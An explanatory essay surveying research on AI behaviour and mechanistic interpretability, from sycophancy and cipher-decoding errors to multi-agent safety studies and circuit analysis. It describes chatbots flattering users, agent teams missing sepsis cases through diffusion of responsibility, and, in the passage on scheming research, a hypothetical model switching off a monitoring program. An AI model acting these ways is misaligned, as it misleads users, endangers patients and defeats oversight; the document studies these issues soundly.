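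If gw is right, the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the pace may hold or increase. If the break is an artefact, it should shrink when someone measures the same models on more text. The fitted line gives 0.156 a year in all three cases.

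## Can AI systems be studied by their behaviour, as animals are?

A forecast of a model's loss doesn't show how the model will treat a user who is wrong, or what it will do when it shares a budget with other models. Biologists have a similar problem. They can rarely trace a decision through an animal's nervous system, but they have learned a great deal by watching animals and experimenting on them.

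In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed studying AI systems by their behaviour, as scientists study animals. Algorithms already influenced which news people saw and who got a loan. Many were too complex to predict from their code, and companies often kept the code secret, so outsiders could observe only inputs and outputs. The algorithms' effects on society were also hard to foresee. Most people who studied these systems had also built them, and few had training in running behavioural experiments.

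The proposal covers three scales. A researcher can study a single machine, for instance by giving a parole-scoring program data unlike its training data. She can study a group of machines, such as trading programs whose reactions to one another cause a sudden crash. Or she can study people and machines together. For example, a news feed affects what people read, and their reading becomes data that changes the feed.

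### Four questions about flattery

Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize for founding the modern study of animal behaviour, distinguished four questions about any behaviour: its mechanism (what triggers and produces it), its development (how the individual acquired it), its function (which consequences make it persist) and its evolution (how it arose in the species). Rahwan and colleagues adapt all four to machines. The answers complement each other, so a full account of a bird's song includes both what the bird learned and what it inherited.

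Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak poem and the chatbot calls it brilliant. To find out why, a researcher could submit the same poem many times, sometimes as the user's own work and sometimes as a stranger's. If the chatbot praises the poem only when it is presented as the user's, the stated authorship triggers the praise, and the researcher can look inside the network for whatever responds to it.

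Models probably learn to flatter partly through training on human ratings, because people tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them. A researcher could test this by comparing a model from before and after that stage of training. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

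Flattery may persist because users enjoy it and come back, so companies keep the versions that flatter. If that is its function, it should become rarer once customers start to leave over it. Flattery could also evolve through inheritance, because developers reuse rating data and train new models on text that older ones wrote. A chatbot could therefore flatter people even if its own makers never rewarded flattery. Dennett's intentional stance would allow us to say that the chatbot wants to please, which may predict the praise but doesn't explain its function or evolution.

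Rahwan and colleagues thought that computer scientists had made good progress on mechanism and development but had paid less attention to function and evolution.

### Predicting errors from the training task

Biologists can sometimes predict what an animal will be good at from the problems it has to solve. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, a related species that depends less on stored seeds. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applied the same reasoning to language models, which are trained mainly on autoregression, the task of predicting the next word of internet text. The paper predicted that probability would affect the models' accuracy even on tasks where it should be irrelevant.

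One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". There is only one right answer, and how common it is as a piece of English should make no difference. But a model that predicts text has to find the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

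The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the coded letters, and the second is how common that answer is in general. A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a fit of zero, so the second factor would never matter. But a slightly uncertain model gives some wrong answers a small positive fit. Suppose the right sentence fits the letters 20 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as common. The wrong sentence is then five times as probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained on this problem should behave roughly as if it did this calculation, not that a model actually carries it out.

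To test the prediction, they took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the result ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. Rare words alone can't explain the difference, since accuracy was lower on the shuffled sentences than on the unshuffled ones containing the same words.

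The models also did worse on rare versions of a task. A cipher that shifts letters by 13 places is more than 100 times as common online as one that shifts them by 12, because people use it to hide puzzle answers. When the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), found effects of probability in five models across 11 tasks.

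This explains the errors as well as describing them, and it predicted failures on tasks that people find easy. It also passes Woodward's test, because accuracy changed when the researchers changed the probability of the answer but kept the task the same. But it doesn't identify the mechanism inside the network.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% on the least likely sentences to 92% on the most likely. The gap between common and rare versions of a task mostly disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. On acronyms, the model got nearly everything right in both versions but produced far more text while working on the rare one. McCoy and colleagues see both the improvement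 and the remaining errors as consistent with their view, since o1's training rewarded reasoning but probably also included a lot of next-word prediction. That is reasonable, but their view could have fit a wide range of results, so these results support it less than the original experiment did.

Newer models make few errors on shift ciphers. In *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), OpenAI's o3-mini decoded 98.4% of seven-letter words across all 25 possible shifts. The tests used only high-probability words, so they don't show whether the model still does worse on low-probability ones. Detecting that effect in the strongest models of 2026 might require harder tasks, or counting how much text a model produces before it answers.

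### Groups of agents

Companies increasingly run language models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a file system, and often assign several agents to one job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as one agent running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to give up some safety or some savings.

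A single agent usually favoured safety. A team of one manager and eight programmers caught fewer cases. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An engineer who knew how one agent behaved, or how a team behaved on one task, could not have predicted the other results.

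The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have seen in experiments where bystanders are slower to help when others are present. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. Among runs that matched on these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

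That calculation relies on correlations, but the researchers also tested interventions. When the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, the share of cases that teams caught rose by 26 points on average. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap much less clearly on the news task, and all the models came from Anthropic, so it is too early to treat it as a general law of AI teams.

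In that study the agents shared a goal. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent served a different user. In one setting, agents working for different researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent improved results at every team size.

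In another setting, agents placed a group order for food or travel, and succeeded if the order respected one user's special request. Separate agents again did worse, but a leader didn't fix the problem. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with only a leader allowed to check out, Opus 5 respected the request 47% of the time, about the same as when they reran the orders unchanged (46%). When they blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, the figure rose to 73%. The request had nearly always been sent in time, but the agent often placed the order before reading it. Two teams can thus fail in the same visible way for different reasons, and the researchers could distinguish those reasons by finding which change helped.

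Some effects can be seen only by studying AI agents as a group. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents at a time chose between services with limited capacity. The researchers added a number to each agent's instructions, either the same one for all nine or a different one for each. Both arrangements used the same set of numbers overall, and agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both, but groups with different numbers completed more requests. Presumably, agents with the same number tended to crowd into the same service.

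### A model that predicts people

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) reversed the method by using an AI system to predict human behaviour. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on text versions of 160 psychology experiments containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or the task's structure. They consider it a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition.

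Critics deny that Centaur explains cognition at all. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's choices shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind them. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that Centaur could recall a list of 256 digits, whereas most people can hold about seven in mind. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared people with several language models, including Centaur, in a task where they chose their own goals, and found that the models chose differently.

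Centaur can help psychologists find explanations, though the critics are right that it is not yet one itself, since a theory of memory should predict where memory fails. In the 2025 *Nature* version of their paper, Binz and colleagues looked for choices in one task that Centaur predicted correctly and a simple, readable model got wrong. Because Centaur had predicted these choices, the simple model's errors could not be pure noise, and they showed where it was missing something. After the researchers revised the simple model, it predicted about as well as Centaur on that task.

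### What behaviour can hide

In the early twentieth century, many psychologists were behaviourists, who wanted to explain behaviour by stimuli and rewards without referring to the mind. This leaves out what an animal has learned but not yet shown in its behaviour. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food at the end. These rats made many more wrong turns than rats that found food there every day. Once food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors fell almost immediately to the level of the others. They had evidently already learned the maze.

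A language model may likewise have knowledge or tendencies that no test has brought out. But Tolman and Honzik discovered the rats' hidden knowledge through behaviour, by changing the reward. Researchers can do the same with a model by changing its instructions or incentives, or by training it a little further. The study of machine behaviour can also include inner causes, since mechanism is one of Tinbergen's questions, and Rahwan and colleagues point out that scientists can take AI systems apart more thoroughly than they can most animals. The objection remains strong when nobody has thought of the change that would reveal a tendency, or when a model behaves differently because it detects a test.

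### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for properties such as personality, which nobody can check directly. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that many had weaknesses in construct validity. For example, a tester might measure flattery by how often a chatbot changes its answer when the user disagrees. But changing an answer when the user is right isn't flattery. The tester could fix this by making half of the objections correct and counting only the times the chatbot gives in to the wrong ones.

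*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two statistical checks. Different tests of the same property should give similar results, and they should agree with each other more than with tests of other properties. If three flattery tests ranked models in the same order as a mathematics exam, the tests would probably be measuring general ability.

Animal researchers test with new material to avoid mistaking memory for skill. In the 1960s, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck at photographs that contained people, and the pigeons still chose correctly when shown photographs they had never seen. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) applied the same control to ciphers by using nonsense words as well as English ones, and models did worse on the nonsense words. GPT-4o was equally accurate on each of the first three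 letters of a word only when the word was English and the cipher shifted letters by three places, as Julius Caesar's did, which suggests that it had partly memorised that cipher.

Wording can distort a result as badly as memory can. When Chen and colleagues asked o3-mini to work out a strategy before decoding, its score on the cipher fell from 98.4% to 24.6%, largely because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The second score alone would have led someone to badly underestimate its ability to decode. McCoy and colleagues count such sensitivity as another effect of training on word sequences. They could still draw conclusions from their own tests because they used the same wording for likely and unlikely sentences and looked only at the difference. Animal researchers similarly vary the side on which food appears, so that they don't mistake an animal that always turns left for one that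 knows where the food is. Varying the wording for a model is easier than varying a task for an animal, since nothing carries over from the previous trial to a fresh copy of the model.

### Anecdotes and blind scoring

In the 1970s, several psychologists tried to teach sign language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan. Some people thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have been naming two things in front of her. Herbert Terrace and colleagues studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs copied what his teacher had just signed.

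*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI scheming, the secret pursuit of goals that people don't want, risks repeating three mistakes of 1970s research on ape language: reading human traits into other agents, relying on anecdotes, and lacking a strong theory. To judge a transcript in which a model seems to plot against its developers, a reader needs to know how many transcripts the researchers looked through and what they had told the model to do.

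Animal researchers avoid relying on anecdotes by recording every trial and adding a comparison in which the supposed motive is absent. Suppose a model switches off a monitoring program in 3 of 100 runs when the program interferes with its task. If it does so just as often when the program doesn't interfere, a wish to escape monitoring is a poor explanation. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 that we should not credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain the behaviour. For a language model, the simpler explanation will often be that it is continuing a familiar kind of story. A researcher can test this by removing the cues that suggest the story.

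A third control protects against the observer's expectations. Around 1900, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, because it had been responding to tiny movements that people made when it reached the right number. Researchers now try to keep observers from knowing which result to expect. Srinivasan and colleagues, however, gave the model that annotated their transcripts each run's final score in advance, though they required it to support every judgement with a quotation. A score showing that a program had missed many patients could have biased the model towards concluding that the agents had neglected to check the program, which would inflate the 84%. The finding that a safety lead helped is more secure, because the researchers measured the benefit from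 the program's decisions about patients and not from the annotations.

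## What would show that a trained network has been understood?

Besides observing a trained network's behaviour, researchers can record every number inside it and remove any part they like. This may not be enough to show how the network works. Biologists have long had similar methods, and some of them doubt how much these methods reveal.

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined his fellow biologists trying to repair a broken radio with about a hundred parts. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see which removals stopped the music. If one part was visibly burnt, they could fix the radio by replacing it, without knowing what it did. If several parts were out of tune, the biologists would probably be stuck, because nothing would look wrong. An engineer could repair either fault, because engineers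 have an exact language for describing how the parts work together.

### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

Lazebnik's story was satire, but Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a real experiment of the same kind. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. Engineers understand it completely. Others had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the simulated chip to see whether these methods would recover what engineers already know.

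First they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 186 transistors were necessary for only one game. Those 186 do simple jobs, such as helping to add two binary digits, that aren't specific to any game, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. Next they recorded the transistors' activity and found a few whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although these transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. A statistical method for finding which regions influence which others identified some connections correctly and others incorrectly. They also summarised the activity of the whole chip as six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.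 But none of the methods revealed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

The test was a little harsh because the researchers recorded only the first seconds of each game. They admit the results would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Still, a complete wiring diagram and a simulation that predicted every transistor's state did not give them an understanding of the chip.

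Jonas and Kording describe what was missing using three levels of analysis that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed for the brain. The computational level is the problem a system solves. The algorithmic level is the steps it takes and how it represents information, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. For one part of the chip, the problem is adding two numbers, the algorithm is to add them digit by digit and carry, and the implementation is a set of transistors wired into logic gates. Jonas and Kording had perfect data on the implementation but could not work out the algorithm from it. People who study a trained network usually start from the same position, knowing every weight and often the task too.

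### Understanding how a network was made

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest that for now the best way to understand a network is through how it was made. Its architecture, its loss and the rule for adjusting its weights fit in under 100 lines of code. The rest of the information in the network comes from the training data, and they doubt that anyone can summarise that part briefly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that recognise everyday objects to be more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them.

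Knowing how a network was made is useful because it lets an engineer change the method and build a new one. But D'Amour and colleagues found that networks made by the same method can behave differently, so the method can't explain what a particular network does. The argument from complexity applies to all of the network's knowledge taken together, and a single behaviour might still have a short explanation.

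### Ways to test an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a particular behaviour.

The easiest test of an explanation is to use it to predict the network's outputs on new inputs without running the network. Success shows that the explanation fits the network's behaviour, but not that it describes how the network produces that behaviour. Someone who knows only that a chip adds numbers can predict its sums without knowing how its circuits compute them.

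Predicting the effect of a change inside the network is harder, and success shows that the changed part matters, but not what it does. Jonas and Kording found exactly which transistors Donkey Kong needed without learning what any of them did.

Three further tests apply to circuits. A circuit is faithful if it gives the same outputs as the whole network when everything else is switched off. It is complete if it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour, so that the behaviour disappears without it. It is minimal if no part can be dropped. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which these tests mislead. An input is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A alone is faithful, because the output is still right when B is switched off, and it is minimal. The same is true of B. A researcher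 could therefore report either part alone and miss half of the mechanism, even though the reported circuit passes two of the three tests.

Checking completeness would expose the mistake, since the network still works without A. Changing single parts would also expose it. If the input is 1 and someone forces A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both parts responds to every such change as the network does.

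Real circuits are harder to judge. Researchers can switch off part of a circuit by setting it to zero or by replacing its value with one from another input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which these two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does not require circuits to be minimal, because finding the smallest one is computationally intractable.

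Another test is to build the network's function by hand. Lillicrap and Kording think a useful description of trained networks would let people write powerful ones directly, without training. Success would show that the description leaves out nothing essential to the task. But it wouldn't show that the trained network works the same way, since a pocket calculator can add as correctly as a neural network while working differently. The evidence is better if the handmade part can replace the original inside the network.

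Repairing a fault in a network shows some control over it, but a repair can take little understanding, as in Lazebnik's example of replacing a radio's burnt part. Engineers can often remove a network's fault by training on corrected examples, without finding the cause. A researcher who correctly predicts which weights to change, and what else the change will affect, has better evidence of understanding.

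In another test, one team trains a network with a hidden flaw and a second team tries to find it. As with the chip, somebody knows the right answer. But the second team may succeed without understanding the network, by trying many inputs or guessing what kind of flaw people tend to plant. Finding one flaw also doesn't show that there are no others.

### The network that learned clock arithmetic

Researchers have analyzed few networks as thoroughly as the one that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a clock with 113 hours, so that 55 plus 71 makes 13. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100% only after about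 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

The network had learned to add by rotation. It turns a number a into the angle wa, where w is a fixed step, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It does the same with the second number, b, and combines the two with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

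It then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

and chooses the answer with the highest score. The right answer scores 1, the most a cosine can reach, because w is chosen so that going once round the clock is a whole number of turns.

On an ordinary clock w is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

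With 113 hours, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, very close to the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses five steps, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113, and adds their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores for the 113 possible answers across all sums. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula built from the sines and cosines of a single step. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five waves from the scores raised the loss a lot, and keeping only the five cut the loss by 70%.

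This explanation does well on most of the tests. Anyone who can add can predict the network's answers, so doing that proves little. But the rotation method also predicts how highly the network scores each wrong answer and which changes will damage it. The five waves are close to a faithful and complete account. When the researchers removed the ten directions through which the waves reach the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing. The waves also pass a version of the minimality test, since the network needs each of them. Replacing the neurons with formulas amounts to rebuilding part of the network by hand. The network had no fault to repair and no planted property to find, although the researchers had not designed it to use trigonometry. The explanation is still incomplete, because the formulas fit 79 neurons less well.

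It also helped explain the late jump. At each stage of training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five waves, and how badly it did on the training sums without them. The rotation method began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the jump, which came while the network was losing what it had memorised. The network lost this because the training rule constantly shrinks the weights, and the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues developed this idea further and correctly predicted two new effects. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising after more training on too few examples. Successful predictions of new effects are stronger evidence of understanding than a good fit to a finished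 network.

Researchers could not have used the measurements by Nanda and colleagues to forecast the jump, because they had to identify the five waves in the finished network before they could look for them earlier in training. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, even though the network had only one layer and learned only one task.

### A second way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks on a clock with 59 hours and found that some of them used a different method. These networks also place the numbers on a circle, but they take the point halfway between the two numbers instead of multiplying sines and cosines. On an ordinary clock, the halfway point between 9 and 5 lies at 210°, half as far from the centre as the numbers. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the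 Pizza algorithm, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle. They call the rotation method the Clock.

The Pizza method has a weakness. The point halfway between 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, and so is the point halfway between 4 and 10, although the first pair adds up to 12 and the second to 2. A network that uses this method should be less sure of its answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. In the scores, the effect appears as an extra factor:

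|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

When Zhong and colleagues limited one such network to a single circle, this formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, while the Clock formula explained 75%. Without the alternative for comparison, 75% might have seemed a good result. The network makes up for its weakness on opposite numbers by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. It got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

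The two main networks in the study differed only in their attention mechanism, which lets a transformer combine information from different inputs. The network whose attention was fixed at a constant setting learned the Pizza method. Other networks ran several imperfect copies of this method side by side or did something more complicated. A correct explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another that gives the same answers. It is also harder to explain why training leads to one method or the other. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes the training process as much less well understood than the finished algorithms.

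### Shorter proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations of how networks work to prove mathematical guarantees about their performance. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copying the numbers they attend to.

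Anyone can prove how accurate such a network is, without understanding it, by running it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives an average accuracy of 99.92%. Someone who knows how the network is organised, and that the order of the numbers hardly affects its output, needs to check only inputs that contain at most three different numbers. That proof took about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 95%. Proofs that relied on the full explanation needed only about 2 million operations, but the best of them guaranteed just 70%.

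The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong. Where the explanation is inaccurate or incomplete, the proof has to use a worst-case bound, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy, so a researcher can't improve the result just by making the explanation more persuasive. The length of the proof and the strength of the guarantee have to be judged together, though, because the 95% proof used only a small part of what Gross and colleagues knew about the networks.

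The method handles small errors badly. Suppose an explanation is slightly off for each of four tables of weights. In the actual network these errors mostly stay small, but unless the proof includes the reason, it has to allow for the worst possible combination of errors, and the guarantee soon becomes worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short reason why such errors stay small. If they are right, a network might be well understood by every other standard and still have no useful short proof, especially if it has many layers.

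### When many explanations pass

The Clock and the Pizza explain different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations of a single network could pass the usual tests. They used a tiny network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check, for each input, whether it is 1 while the other is 0.

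The network had two layers of three neurons, so the researchers could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 interpretations, meaning ways of assigning logical steps to its neurons that fitted their activity. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for where in the network their steps could be happening. They found 159 places that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm. In slightly larger networks, the number of interpretations rose steeply, and no network had exactly one.

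XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a circuit needs only four right answers to pass. An explanation of the modular addition network had to match it on 12,769 sums, which rules out far more candidates. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several tasks at once, they found fewer explanations, but still more than one. Larger models can also have several explanations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found such alternatives in language models, more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low.

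This may sometimes be harmless. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics and get the same predictions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes earlier work that found different-looking circuits carrying out the same computation, but its own circuits were not interchangeable. Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept any explanation that lets them do so. That seems right for the conditions researchers have tested. Outside those conditions, explanations that describe different mechanisms can predict different outcomes, just as Breiman's equally accurate models could.

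### How much work the mapping does

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers must first say which activity in the network corresponds to which step. This approach is called causal abstraction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested it on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses that to choose the answer. To test whether a network does the same, a researcher finds the activity that supposedly stores the order, replaces it with activity from a sentence with the other order, and sees whether the network's answer switches as the algorithm predicts.

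Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping between activity and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. This is a new form of Newman's objection to structural realism. In their experiments, a flexible mapping matched the algorithm to language models with random, untrained weights 100% of the time, even though these models couldn't solve the task. Such a model still carries information about the sentence it received, so the mapping itself can compute the order of the names and then produce whatever activity leads to the desired answer.

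The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which take weighted sums of the network's activity. In the same experiments, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after the model was fully trained. The restriction makes sense if networks store information linearly, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that no pretrained language model was then known to store a variable of this kind in any other way. But linear mappings can also give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes one that made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject decided whether the verb was singular or plural.

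Repeating the whole procedure on an untrained network catches the most basic of these mistakes. If the match is just as good there, it isn't evidence of anything the network learned. The Othello board result passed a check of this kind, because the probes recovered the board far less accurately from an untrained network.

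## How much of a large language model has been understood?

A large language model is much harder to explain than the small network that learned clock arithmetic. It has dozens of layers, may have more than a million neurons, and handles many tasks. Nobody knows in advance which algorithms it has learned, so researchers usually try to break its internal activity into parts people can label, then work out how those parts combine to produce a particular answer.

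### Splitting activations into features

A language model represents each token of its input as a list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to these numbers. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons then processes each token separately.

The obvious way to start is to ask what makes each neuron respond, but early answers were discouraging. One neuron in an image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons gives each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron of its own. The activations x are then a sum:

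x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Each f is the direction of one concept, or feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is present. Most of the a's are zero at any moment.

Two numbers can hold three features in this way if the directions are 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying x by a feature's direction entry by entry and adding up the results checks for that feature. If only the first feature is present, the three checks give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative numbers with zero gives the right answer. If the first two are both present, their checks each give 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are present at once.

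A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover the directions. It turns the activations into a much longer list z, most of which is zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

z = max(Wx + b, 0)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training adjusts the weights W and D and the constants b and c to lower the loss |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ). The first term penalises a bad copy and the second penalises using many features at once. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, with 80 to 320 active at a time, depending on the setting. To label a feature, a researcher or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly. Features from early autoencoders included ones for DNA sequences and legal terms.

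Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace the real activations at a single layer with the copy, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

### From Dallas to Austin

Labelled features don't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. For this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs. They trained features to reproduce what a model's neurons compute, which gave them a "replacement model" made of parts that are easier to label. For a given prompt, they add an error term wherever the features get the neurons' output wrong, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. With attention held fixed, the effects of earlier features on a later one simply add up:

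input to feature t = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Each a is the activation of an earlier feature, and each w is that feature's weight towards t. Each product is an arrow in the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the weak ones, and researchers group similar features by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released the year before. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly answered "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut as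 well.

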